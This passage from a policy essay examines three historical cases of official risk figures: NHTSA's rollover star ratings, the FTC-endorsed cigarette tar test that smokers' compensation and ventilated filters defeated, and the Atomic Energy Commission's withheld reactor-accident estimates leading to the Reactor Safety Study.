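Congress had asked the National Academies whether SSF was scientifically valid and whether it gave the public practical, useful information. In the Transportation Research Board's *An Assessment of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Rating System* (2002), their committee answered yes to the first question and largely no to the second. It found that both physics and crash data show that a higher SSF makes a rollover less likely. It added that driving tests should complement SSF because they show whether a driver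 can avoid losing control.

The committee's final chapter, the National Academies' *Summary, Major Findings, and Recommendations for a Future Approach*, criticized how NHTSA had converted SSF into stars. Using only five bands discarded much of the information in the crash data, especially for top-heavy vehicles, where a small change in SSF matters most. An SUV with an SSF of 1.03 gets one star and an SUV at 1.04 gets two, although they are almost equally stable. An SUV at 1.12 also gets two. The committee suggested more bands or a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100.

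It also agreed with the Alliance that NHTSA should have used logistic regression, the usual method for outcomes that either happen or don't. The agency had tried this and got a similar but flatter curve. On that curve, an SSF of 1.45, the threshold for five stars, implied a 12 percent chance of rolling over instead of 10 percent. NHTSA kept its original curve, partly because the round numbers were easier to explain and partly because it believed manufacturers might already be designing to the proposed bands.

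The evidence that buyers understood the ratings was weaker still. NHTSA had relied on focus groups, six in 1999 and twelve in November 2000. Some people in the later groups were unsure whether more stars meant a better vehicle, and NHTSA rewrote the explanation afterward. The committee wanted interviews, repeated rounds of testing and a large trial before publication. It also worried that buyers might confuse the rollover stars with NHTSA's crash-test stars, which show how well a vehicle protects people in a crash. It found no data on whether anyone used the rollover ratings to choose a car.

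Even so, the committee called SSF a reasonable initial basis for consumer information until a driving test could be added, and it did not recommend withdrawing the ratings.

### The driving test arrives

The committee saw no insurmountable engineering barrier to a driving test. But given the "protracted history" of NHTSA's efforts, it doubted that ratings combining one with SSF would appear in the near future. NHTSA announced them in October 2003, about 20 months later, and they took effect with the 2004 model year. The agency chose a maneuver called the fishhook, which Toyota had originally developed. It imitates a driver who drops two wheels off the road, panics and steers back too hard:

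1. Technicians load the vehicle to represent five occupants.
2. The driver approaches in a straight line, releases the throttle and triggers a steering machine at 35 mph.
3. The machine turns the steering wheel about 270 degrees in under half a second. It waits until the body has leaned as far as it will go, then steers equally far the other way.
4. If both inside wheels rise at least two inches at the same time, the vehicle has tipped up. If not, the driver tries again at higher speeds, up to 50 mph.

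NHTSA built a new statistical model that used both SSF and whether a vehicle tipped up in the maneuvers. It fitted the model, this time by logistic regression, to 86,000 crashes involving 25 vehicles it had tested this way.

If NHTSA had rushed its choice of driving test, it could have picked a badly flawed one. According to its *Consumer Information Regulations; Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rollover Resistance* (2002), BMW, DaimlerChrysler, Mitsubishi and Volkswagen supported a double lane change, in which the driver swerves out of a lane and back as fast as possible. The agency tried it on four SUVs, and the one that tipped most readily in other maneuvers got the best score. Another SUV scored better when testers put weights on its roof. The lane change measured agility, and ratings based on it would have encouraged buyers to choose at least one vehicle unusually prone to tipping.

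The fishhook test stopped distinguishing between vehicles within a few years. Pai (2017), in *Trends and Rollover-Reduction Effectiveness of Static Stability Factor in Passenger Vehicles*, weighted the results by sales and found that 33 percent of tested SUVs tipped up in model year 2005, 5 percent in 2007 and none from 2008 to 2013. No pickup or van tipped up from 2008 either. Once every vehicle passed, differences in the ratings came from SSF alone. The test may still have led manufacturers to fix the worst designs, but stability control was spreading in the same years and probably helped vehicles pass.

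### What happened to vehicles

Claims Journal (2005) reported that only one SUV earned four stars in 2001, whereas 24 did in 2005. That looks like a triumph for the ratings, but longer trends make it less clear. Walz (2005), in *Trends in the Static Stability Factor of Passenger Cars, Light Trucks*, calculated sales-weighted averages up to model year 2003, and Pai continued them from 2004:

| Model year | Cars | SUVs | Pickups | Minivans |
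| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | 1.37 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 2000 | 1.42 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2003 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2004 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 2013 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.27 |

The average SSF for SUVs stayed between 1.06 and 1.11 from 1975 to 2000, then rose to 1.14 in 2001, the first year of the ratings. The rise came too soon for the ratings to be an obvious cause, because a new design takes years to reach the showroom. Walz thought it unlikely that ratings introduced in 2001 could have influenced SSF by 2003. However, manufacturers may have acted in anticipation, because NHTSA had been talking about rollover labels since 1994.

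The main rival explanation for the rise in SSF is a change in buyers' tastes. Crossovers, which are SUVs built more like cars, went from 15 percent of SUV sales in 2000 to 37 percent in 2003. Their SSF was about 0.09 higher than that of traditional SUVs, so the shift in sales alone accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06 rise in those three years. Safety Research & Strategies thought buyers' taste for comfort and convenience had probably influenced designs more than the ratings had.

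The other vehicles fit this explanation fairly well. Minivans improved greatly before any ratings existed. Pickups had ratings from 2001 but did not improve, and their average fell from 1.21 in 2004 to 1.18 in 2013. Pai suggests that heavier pickups were becoming more popular. Part of the fall may not be real, because the 2004 figure covers only 45 percent of pickup sales and Walz's figure for the year before was already 1.18. The 2004 SUV figure has the same weakness, since it covers only 39 percent of sales.

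Whatever caused it, the improvement in SUVs was worth having. Pai estimated that each rise of 0.01 in SSF cuts the odds that a light truck (a category that includes SUVs) will roll over as the first event in a single-vehicle crash by 5.75 percent. The SUV average rose by 0.04 between 2004 and 2013, which multiplies the odds by

(1 − 0.0575)⁴ ≈ 0.79,

a reduction of about 21 percent. If an SUV had a 25 percent chance of rolling over in such a crash before, it would have about a 21 percent chance afterwards.

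Stability control did much more. Pai estimated that fitting it to all vehicles rather than none cuts the same odds by 69 percent for light trucks and 59 percent for cars. Those figures leave out the crashes that stability control prevents altogether. Matching the 69 percent through shape alone would require raising SSF by about 0.20. The SUV with the 60-inch track would have to lower its center of gravity from 27 inches to about 23, which would make it close to an ordinary car. In 2006, NHTSA proposed making stability control compulsory after comparing the crash records of vehicles with and without it. That case did not depend on an agreed way to rate rollover resistance.

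### What the wait bought and what it cost

The metric NHTSA adopted in 2001 was the one manufacturers had proposed in 1973, so waiting did not produce a new one. It did produce better evidence. In 1973 the case for SSF rested mostly on physics, and a careful agency could reasonably have wanted crash data before rating anyone's cars. Laboratories also got better at measuring the center of gravity, which some commenters still called difficult and unrepeatable in 1992. But NHTSA could have given buyers SSF figures while it collected crash reports and improved its instruments. The first 14 years of delay are defensible, but the last 13 are much harder to justify, because by December 1987 NHTSA had already accepted that SSF could reasonably predict what the star ratings were later meant to predict.

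The driving test is the best argument for waiting, because it was a real improvement and depended on steering machines that NHTSA first tried in the late 1990s. But the agency had failed to settle on a driving test in the 28 years before it published the imperfect ratings, and it completed one less than three years afterward, under an order from Congress. Publishing the first ratings did not hinder work on the better measure, and the crash data behind them let NHTSA check what the new test added.

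It is harder to estimate how many deaths the delay caused. Light trucks, including SUVs, grew from 18 percent of registered passenger vehicles in 1975 to 40 percent in 2004, and for most of that time buyers had no official figures for comparing their stability. Earlier ratings would have saved few lives if buyers had ignored them. But rollovers were killing about 10,000 people a year, so the ratings would have saved many if even a modest share of buyers had chosen a more stable vehicle, or if manufacturers had started lowering their SUVs a decade earlier.

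## When the agreed measure itself misleads: cigarette tar and nicotine

Cigarette tar ratings probably harmed the people who used them, which nobody showed for the tire grades and rollover stars, though those were crude. For about forty years, American smokers could compare brands using ratings from a standard test the government endorsed, and many switched to cigarettes with low ratings instead of quitting. This is the strongest historical support for P3, the premise that misleading figures do more harm than no figures.

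Tar is the particulate matter in tobacco smoke, minus water and nicotine. In the early 1950s researchers linked smoking to lung cancer and found that painting tar on the backs of mice could cause cancer. Smokers who did not quit had good reason to want cigarettes with less tar.

### Rival figures in the 1950s

In 1955 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, issued guides on cigarette advertising. Companies could not claim low tar without scientific proof that the claim was true and the difference significant, but they could still advertise filters. Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, reports that filter cigarettes grew from 10 percent of the market in 1954 to about 35 percent in 1957, yet many produced as much tar and nicotine as unfiltered ones, or more. Lorillard weakened the filter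 on its Kent brand until a Kent gave more tar than the company's unfiltered Old Gold. Without figures, smokers judged cigarettes by whether they had a filter, which was almost useless as a guide.

In March 1957 *Consumer Reports* published new measurements of tar and nicotine. *Reader's Digest* followed that summer, and Congress held hearings on filter advertising. Companies quickly began reformulating their cigarettes and advertising the results, which became known as the "tar derby". One advertisement read "Today's Marlboro -- 22% less tar, 34% less nicotine". Calfee cites estimates that the average nicotine yield fell by about a third between 1957 and 1959, from 2.76 to 1.82 milligrams per cigarette, and that tar fell roughly in proportion. He warns that the quality of such data is unknown.

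FTC staff have disagreed about how good the advertised figures were. In *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, Peeler describes "a multitude of inconsistent, noncomparable claims". Calfee, an economist at the agency, in effect argues that the numbers had a scientific basis, since the magazines used well-established laboratories and the manufacturers used similar methods and sometimes had the same laboratory check their results. Both could be right. The Marlboro claim may have accurately described how the brand had changed, but it did not help a smoker choose between Marlboro and Kent.

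The FTC tried to settle on a uniform test at a two-day conference in February 1958. According to press reports that Calfee cites, the scientists thought existing methods were satisfactory, but some manufacturers objected to the FTC's plan to imitate the smoking pattern of a person who inhales a great deal. Later that year the agency concluded that no reliable, uniform method existed, and it dropped the project. *Consumer Reports* began using the rejected method for its own ratings. Disagreement about whose smoking the test should represent seems to have been a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge.

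### The 1960 agreement and Calfee's case against it

In late 1959 the FTC told manufacturers that it would treat any tar figure as an implied health claim, and that they would need evidence of a significant health benefit. Its chairman, Earl Kintner, said tar claims might be misleading because of "the absence of a satisfactory uniform testing method" and the lack of proof that low tar helped the smoker. These two reasons match P1 and P2 almost word for word. In February 1960 Kintner announced that the industry had agreed to stop advertising tar and nicotine.

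No company could have met the demand for proof quickly. Lung cancer develops slowly and low-tar cigarettes were new, so the first evidence about their effect on cancer appeared only in the 1970s.

People in the industry expected the agreement to help Reynolds and American Tobacco, the two largest companies, which had never advertised tar figures. Liggett & Myers and Brown & Williamson had just launched low-tar brands and could no longer advertise those brands' main advantage. Brown & Williamson reportedly resisted strongly before giving in.

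Calfee argues that the agreement removed the pressure on companies to lower tar. Cigarette companies as a group want smokers not to think about disease, but a small company can profit by reminding them of it and implying that its own brand is less dangerous. It wins customers from its rivals, while the whole industry shares the cost of frightening people. Because any company can gain this way, companies find it hard to stop one another from doing it, and in Calfee's view the FTC gave them the enforcement they lacked.

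The timing fits his argument. *Reader's Digest* tested cigarettes again in 1963 and found their tar and nicotine substantially unchanged since 1961. It blamed the advertising ban. The magazine was still publishing ratings, so the stall suggests that its figures had little influence on manufacturers unless the companies could also use them to sell cigarettes. The average yield kept falling, though far more slowly, presumably because smokers switched brands.

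This is still only one episode. Companies may have made the easiest reductions by 1960, and the publicity of 1957 had faded. More seriously, Calfee counts a lower measured yield as a better cigarette. Cigarette sales per person had fallen in 1953 and 1954, when advertisements played on the fear of cancer, but sales rose rapidly during the tar derby. Some smokers may have taken the lower numbers as a reason to keep smoking.

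### How the test worked

The FTC reversed its policy in March 1966, two years after the Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Companies could now state tar and nicotine yields if they made no health claims and used the Cambridge Filter Method to test their cigarettes. The agency had not received the proof of benefit it demanded in 1960, but it no longer treated a tar figure as a health claim. It began testing cigarettes in its own laboratory in 1967, and in 1970 most of the large manufacturers agreed to print its ratings in their advertisements.

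The test works like this:

1. A technician places the cigarette in the holder of a smoking machine.
2. The machine draws a puff of 35 milliliters over two seconds, and repeats this once a minute.
3. It stops when the cigarette has burned down to a set length. For a filter cigarette, that is 3 millimeters from the paper overwrap around the filter.
4. A filter pad traps the particles in the smoke. The laboratory weighs them and subtracts the water and nicotine, which leaves the tar.

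Tobacco industry researchers had chosen the puff settings arbitrarily in 1936, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001). Nearly all cigarettes were then unfiltered and about the same size. The fixed settings let laboratories compare brands under identical conditions, but they also let manufacturers design cigarettes to suit the test. A longer overwrap made the machine stop earlier, although a person could still smoke the tobacco underneath. Faster-burning paper reduced how many puffs the machine could take.

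The most important change was to put tiny holes in the filter, which let in air that dilutes the smoke. The holes usually sit 11 to 15 millimeters from the mouth end, where the machine's holder leaves them open. In tests of 32 American brands, this air made up between 0 and 83 percent of each puff.

### How a smoker gets a high dose from a low-tar cigarette

People do not smoke the way the machine does. Across 32 studies of smokers, the average puff was 43 milliliters and the average gap between puffs was 34 seconds. Smokers are also addicted to nicotine, so when a cigarette delivers less of it, they take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs, or smoke more cigarettes, which is called compensatory smoking. Because tar and nicotine come in a fairly fixed ratio, a smoker who makes up the missing nicotine also makes up the tar.

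Suppose that two cigarettes contain the same tobacco and that each milliliter of undiluted smoke carries 0.05 milligrams of tar. The regular cigarette has no holes. The light one has enough holes to make each puff 40 percent air. The machine takes ten puffs from each:

Regular: 10 × 35 × 0.05 = 17.5 mg

Light: 10 × 35 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 10.5 mg

A woman who has been smoking the regular cigarette exactly as the machine does switches to the light one, expecting 40 percent less tar. She now takes 12 puffs of 50 milliliters each:

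12 × 50 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 18 mg

She gets slightly more tar than before, from puffs well within the normal range. Repeating the machine test would not reveal the problem, because the machine would measure 10.5 milligrams every time.

If she kept to ten puffs, she could match her old dose by taking puffs of 35/0.6, or about 58 milliliters. With a cigarette whose puffs are 83 percent air, she would need puffs of 35/0.17, or about 206 milliliters, which is impractical. Smokers of these brands can instead cover the ventilation holes with their lips or fingers, often without knowing that the holes exist.

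Covering the filter's ventilation holes matters much less for ordinary light cigarettes than for those with the lowest tar ratings. In experiments that the National Cancer Institute reviewed, covering the holes more than tripled smokers' exposure to carbon monoxide from Carlton, which the machine rated at 1 milligram of tar, but made no difference with Marlboro Lights. Smokers of the popular light brands probably compensate mostly by taking bigger puffs.

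The FTC defended the test on the grounds that it measured relative yields, meaning that a person who smoked two cigarettes in the same way would get tar in proportion to their ratings. A federal court accepted this defense in 1983, in a case about Brown & Williamson's Barclay cigarette. Barclay had received a 1-milligram rating with air channels that stayed open in the machine but, according to competitors, closed between a smoker's lips. Relative yields were still of little use to someone choosing a brand, because people did not smoke high-yield and low-yield cigarettes in the same way.

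### Lower yields without the expected benefit

The ratings fell, as hoped. The agency told the Senate in its *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2007) that only 2 percent of cigarettes had tar ratings of 15 milligrams or less in 1968, compared with over 83.5 percent of those sold in 2007.

The National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no apparent benefit to public health. Smokers who chose to switch to brands with lower tar and nicotine yields appeared to take in as much nicotine as before. The American Cancer Society began large studies of death rates in 1959 and 1982. Smokers in the second study used cigarettes with much lower yields, but their lung cancer risk from smoking was higher, even after researchers adjusted for how many cigarettes people smoked and for how many years.

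Several studies that compared smokers of different brands, however, found less lung cancer among those who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes. The Institute suggested that people who choose such brands worry more about their health and may be more likely to quit later. In a study that records only the brand someone smoked at the start, the benefit of quitting would then look like a benefit of the cigarette. That explanation is plausible but unproven, and the Institute placed the burden of proof on anyone claiming a benefit. Its conclusion does not rule out a small reduction in risk.

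A useless number does harm only if people would have done better without it. Many smokers switched to low-yield brands because they thought them safer or a step toward quitting, and the Institute judged that the marketing of these brands may have discouraged people from quitting. Even a modest effect could have caused many deaths, but the Institute did not estimate how many people would otherwise have quit. Smokers would also have had misleading cues without the ratings, since they had flocked to filters in the mid-1950s with no figures to go on.

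### What the FTC and the manufacturers knew

The belief that less tar meant less disease was reasonable in 1966, when the Public Health Service said that most of the scientific evidence strongly supported it. The FTC knew that its machine did not imitate people, and stated in 1967 that "No two human smokers smoke in the same way." But it did not know that smokers would systematically cancel out the differences between brands. There were hints of this. Many people already believed that smokers who switched to filters smoked more, and around 1960 Camel, an unfiltered brand, ran the slogan "Are you smoking more now but enjoying it less?"

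Stronger public evidence came in 1983, when Neal Benowitz and colleagues measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in smokers' blood. This let them check cigarettes' rated nicotine yields without relying on how a machine puffed. They found little or no relation between those yields and how much nicotine smokers took in.

Internal documents used by the National Cancer Institute show that cigarette manufacturers recognized by 1961 that smokers would try to keep up their nicotine intake. In 1975, researchers at Philip Morris found that Marlboro smokers "did not achieve any reduction in smoke intake" when they smoked Marlboro Lights. Companies also designed cigarettes to give low readings on the testing machine and higher doses to people. A 1984 British American Tobacco document recommended such designs "irrespective of the ethics involved".

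The FTC asked the public about compensation in 1983. Philip Morris, Reynolds and American Brands replied that it was not relevant to the test. Health charities asked for research and a better method. The agency changed nothing because it saw no consensus on what to do, and the evidence at the time suggested that lower tar might have reduced lung cancer deaths. Jon Leibowitz, an FTC commissioner, later wrote that the companies had never given the agency their research showing that lower ratings did not mean lower intake. The companies had relevant measurements but kept them secret.

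### The FTC withdraws its support

In 1997 the FTC proposed adding a second test with more intense puffing. Manufacturers defended the existing test, and health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. The National Cancer Institute's 2001 report was part of the response, but no agreed replacement followed.

The FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance in November 2008 by a vote of 4 to 0 and gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2008). The guidance had assumed that the ratings would help smokers reduce their risk, but scientists now agreed that the ratings did not. Smokers were likely to believe that a cigarette with a lower rating would give them proportionately less tar. The agency's name on the test also undermined its efforts to tell people not to trust the numbers.

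The four largest American manufacturers asked the FTC to keep the guidance until someone approved a replacement. Philip Morris warned of a new tar derby in which each company would measure yields in its own way. The FTC answered that waiting was unreasonable because scientists had not agreed on a new method and nobody could say when they would. The manufacturers were using the lack of a better metric to defend a bad one, whereas in 1960 the FTC had kept figures out of advertisements on the grounds that there was no agreed way to measure them.

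The FTC also rejected the companies' suggestion of disclaimers such as "results may vary". Companies could still publish tar figures if they were truthful and not misleading. The FTC mainly withdrew the government's endorsement, which had helped the companies in court as well as in advertising. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trade Commission Guidance Regarding Tar and Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes* (2008) describes a case in which the Illinois Supreme Court relied partly on the guidance when it held that Philip Morris was not liable for its "light" and "low tar" labels. The FTC had never defined those terms.

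### Agreed but not valid

By 1970 there was a uniform test for tar, which Kintner had found missing in 1960, and most large manufacturers had agreed to use it. The ratings still misled smokers, because the amount of tar a machine collects is a poor proxy for the amount a person inhales. P2 is the claim that figures will mislead without an agreed metric. An agreed metric makes figures comparable, which those in 1950s advertisements often were not, but it does not make them valid.

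Agreement on the measure may even have made the damage worse, because it gave cigarette designers a single test to beat and smokers a reason to trust the result. NHTSA's fear that buyers would trust a government grade too much was much more justified for cigarettes than for tires, because the error in the cigarette test was systematic and the companies had learned to exploit it.

The rival figures of the 1950s were probably no more valid, since they also came from machines. If the tar derby had continued, companies might well have turned to ventilation holes even without an official test. A 1956 Philip Morris memo had already recommended ventilation as a "counter-attack" against health claims about smoking. Calfee may therefore be right that the 1960 agreement slowed the fall in measured tar, even if a faster fall would have saved few lives.

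The case supports P3 when a figure is both influential and invalid, but it gives little support to waiting for agreement. Regulators needed to compare the ratings with what smokers actually absorbed before endorsing them, and to withdraw their endorsement once the two diverged. In the meantime, companies could have told smokers, without any metric, that the filter had holes and that covering them would let in more smoke.

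European law still uses a similar machine test, the ISO method, to enforce its limits on tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. DutchNews.nl's *Tar, nicotine in cigarettes far exceed official test results* (2018) reported that the Dutch public health institute had tested 100 brands that year with the filter holes covered and a more intense method, and found up to 26 times the stated amounts. Most smokers do not cover all the holes, so that figure is no better as an estimate of a typical smoker's dose, but it shows how much the result depends on the settings. A court in Rotterdam later ruled that the official method took too little account of blocked holes. The case went to appeal, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) reports its April 2026 ruling that the anti-smoking foundation behind the case could not rely on any other method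 to have cigarettes taken off the market, because it had access to the official standards.

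## When the harm can be estimated but not its probability: nuclear reactor accidents

By 1957, US government scientists could estimate how many people a reactor disaster might kill, but they had no sound way to estimate how likely one was. Their measurement of the risk was therefore incomplete, unlike the tar test, which gave smokers a complete, official measurement that misled them. When the scientists produced a much larger estimate of the harm in 1965, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, decided not to publish it. P1, the premise that there is no agreed metric, was true of the probability but much less true of the harm.

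### Probability and consequence

A risk depends on how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. A common way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected deaths per reactor-year = probability of an accident per reactor-year × deaths per accident

Suppose a reactor accident would kill 3,400 people. If its probability is one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), the expected toll for each reactor is 0.0034 deaths a year, or about one death every 300 years. At a probability of one in 500, the expected toll is nearly seven deaths a year. Someone who hears only "3,400 deaths" cannot tell these cases apart and may find both alarming.

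A probability alone can be just as misleading, because "one in a million" sounds safe whether the accident would kill three people or 30,000. In 2000, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that studies of individual nuclear plants gave probabilities without consequences, which was "only half of the risk equation".

Even the product of probability and harm doesn't show whether a risk comes from one big accident or many small ones. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed a limit on accident risk that was extra strict for the largest accidents, because he believed the public minded one big accident more than many small ones. Readers who share that view need to see the probability and the harm separately.

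### The worst case of 1957

Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear disaster, and manufacturers would not build reactors without cover. Before voting on government insurance, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) how likely a major accident was and what its consequences would be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory carried out the study, which the AEC published as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), better known as WASH-740. Walker (1992) recounts this history in *Containing the Atom*, drawing on the agency's files.

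Its worst case assumed that a reactor released a large amount of radioactivity under very unfavorable conditions. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an antinuclear newsletter, notes that the hypothetical reactor was 30 miles upwind of a major city. The scientists estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

The probability estimate was only an educated guess, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor-year. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that some experts refused to give any number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that anyone could.

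WASH-740 was therefore an interim disclosure that openly stated its uncertainty. It had little effect on Congress, which passed the Price-Anderson Act with little debate. The act added $500 million of government insurance to the $60 million that private insurers offered.

### The larger figures of 1964 and 1965

The act covered only plants licensed by August 1967. At a 1964 hearing on the law, Congressman Chet Holifield casually asked the AEC to update WASH-740 before requesting an extension of the act. Some people expected the update to estimate less damage, since engineers had added safety systems and better containment buildings, the sealed structures that keep radioactivity in if a reactor fails. But reactors had also grown, and the new study assumed a plant of 1,000 electrical megawatts, up from 100 to 200 in WASH-740.

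Kenneth Downes and his team at Brookhaven again looked for the worst accident that nobody could show to be impossible. They assumed that the reactor core melted, the safety systems failed and the containment building had a large hole. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. The team then left casualties out of its work because the figures were so doubtful and would certainly provoke an emotional reaction. The team estimated the damage at $17 billion and the seriously contaminated area at 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometers. Downes told AEC officials that radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

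These results left the AEC without a good option. If the study assumed that the safety systems worked, the estimated harm outside the plant would be so small that Congress might ask why the owners needed government insurance. If it assumed that they failed, opponents of nuclear power would have a frightening number to quote.

### Two attempts at a probability

Clifford Beck, who led the AEC's side of the study, hoped to set the damage estimates against a very low probability of catastrophe. His contractor, the Planning Research Corporation, first tried to estimate that probability from operating experience. American reactors of various types had run for about 1,500 reactor-years. From that record, the firm was 95 percent certain that the probability of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year.

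If the probability of a catastrophe is p per reactor-year, the chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without one is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰. With p at 1/500, that chance is about 5 percent, so a higher p would make the clean record surprising. That makes 1/500 an upper limit. The firm believed the true probability was lower, but the record could not establish how much lower. Demonstrating one in a million the same way would take about three million reactor-years without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Any rare disaster, including one caused by AI, presents the same difficulty.

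The second attempt combined expert judgment, some failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems. It put the probability of an accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year (one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion). *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the AEC's regulatory staff considered these estimates useless. Even the highest estimate implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one accident. The highest and lowest estimates also differed by a factor of 100 million, and neither properly accounted for several safety systems failing together.

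Multiplying the 45,000 deaths by these probabilities shows how little anyone knew about the overall risk. The one-in-500 limit gives 90 expected deaths per reactor-year, and the most optimistic estimate gives about one death every 200 billion years.

### Why the AEC kept the update secret

The documents Walker found suggest that fear of the public's reaction mattered more than the missing probability, though that was a real problem too. Stanley Szawlewicz, an official in the AEC's reactor development division, warned that opponents, "including the coal lobby", would ignore any statement about how improbable the accident was. He wanted to change the study to cover less extreme accidents. An industry committee asked the AEC to summarize the whole study in a few bland phrases. Its chairman, Harold Vann, also objected on technical grounds, arguing that the assumptions were so unrealistic that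 the results were meaningless.

Beck at first proposed publishing a general summary, followed months later by a detailed report that did not mention the insurance question. The AEC then considered and rejected a "Long Form" and a "Short Form", neither of which contained the damage figures. In June 1965 it told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that a major accident was now less likely but that the consequences could be "substantially more" than in WASH-740. Walker considers the letter accurate, but it hid the work behind it. One commissioner persuaded the trade journal *Nucleonics* not to report on the study. Another, John Palfrey, told the antinuclear campaigner David Pesonen that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

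Palfrey had earlier argued for publication. The AEC was considering reactors in cities while telling Congress that the industry needed protection from the cost of an accident. He said this amounted to asking large populations to accept a risk that the manufacturers would not take, and that withholding the study would make the agency look even worse.

The AEC knew no more about the probability when it published WASH-740 than it did in 1965. But by then the damage figures were worse and local campaigns had begun to fight proposed plants. Still, a credible low probability would have made the damage figures less frightening, and the AEC might then have published both. Walker calls the AEC's decision "inept as well as ill-advised" and says its commitment to developing nuclear power compromised its regulation.

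Too many people knew about the study for it to stay secret. Pesonen accused the AEC of suppressing it in *The Nation* in October 1965. When Senator Mike Gravel asked for it in 1970, the AEC refused but promised him a new study. The agency released the update in 1973, after Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue.

### How a fault tree works

The new study needed a way to estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened. Engineers at Bell Labs had developed one, called a fault tree, in 1962 for the US missile program. A fault tree starts with a failure of the whole system and works backward through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers have data on these smaller failures because pumps, valves and switches break fairly often.

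Imagine an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor alone. Each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. Both run on the same power supply, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Cooling is lost if the power fails, or if pump A and pump B both fail:

1. For the two pumps, "and" means multiplying: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
2. For the power supply or the pumps, "or" means adding, as long as the numbers are small: 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011.

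The system fails about once in 900 attempts. An engineer who looked only at the pumps would have estimated once in 10,000. The tree also shows that a third pump would barely help, since it would lower the total probability of failure only from 0.0011 to about 0.0010, but that a separate power supply for each pump would help a great deal.

Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because workers maintained both incorrectly, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose one in ten of each pump's failures comes from a mistake that workers make on both. The chance of losing both pumps this way is 0.001, ten times the 0.0001 from step 1, and the chance of losing cooling rises to about 0.0021. Engineers can easily add a common cause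 to the tree once someone has thought of it, but they cannot tell from the calculation whether they have missed one.

Estimates of the probability of a reactor failure can differ enormously. Around 1969 the AEC and the manufacturers argued about how often a reactor would fail to shut down after a disturbance. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, took into account that one cause can disable several parts at once, and estimated about one failure in 1,000 attempts. A shared manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor. General Electric estimated less than one failure in 400 trillion attempts, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, dismissed as the product of "fake probabilities".

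### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 Hanauer recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the new study. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The AEC's leaders mostly hoped the study would supersede WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey resisted including consequences, and joked that he would oppose the study if it showed even one death. He relented in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the probability of a meltdown with serious health effects at one in a million.

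About 60 people worked on the study for three years, and it cost about $4 million. They combined fault trees with event trees, which start from a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and trace what happens if each safety system works or fails. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the cooling system in the example then fails 0.0011 of the time, both failures happen together about once in 900,000 years. The team did this for a very large number of accident sequences, then estimated how much radioactivity would escape and whom it would harm. Engineers now call this method probabilistic risk assessment.

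The August 1974 draft surprised even Rasmussen. It put the probability of a meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, or about one every 170 years among 100 reactors. The main causes were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, whereas regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. But the draft also found that most meltdowns would do less harm than people had feared.

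These findings were useful for making reactors safer, but the summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) had a different purpose. It put a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion per year, compared with one in 2 million for lightning. Its graphs showed that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteors to kill large numbers of people. But the graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers, which the summary explained in a footnote. The stated uncertainty in the probabilities was a factor of five in either direction.

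The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulation in January 1975, after Congress broke up the AEC. By then the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) had published its regulatory staff's review of the draft. The reviewers called the study a breakthrough and thought it overestimated the probability of a meltdown. But they warned that the result was "only as good as human imagination has permitted". They found no calculation behind the stated uncertainty in the overall risk, thought the study had dismissed severe earthquakes too easily, and questioned using two plants to represent 100.

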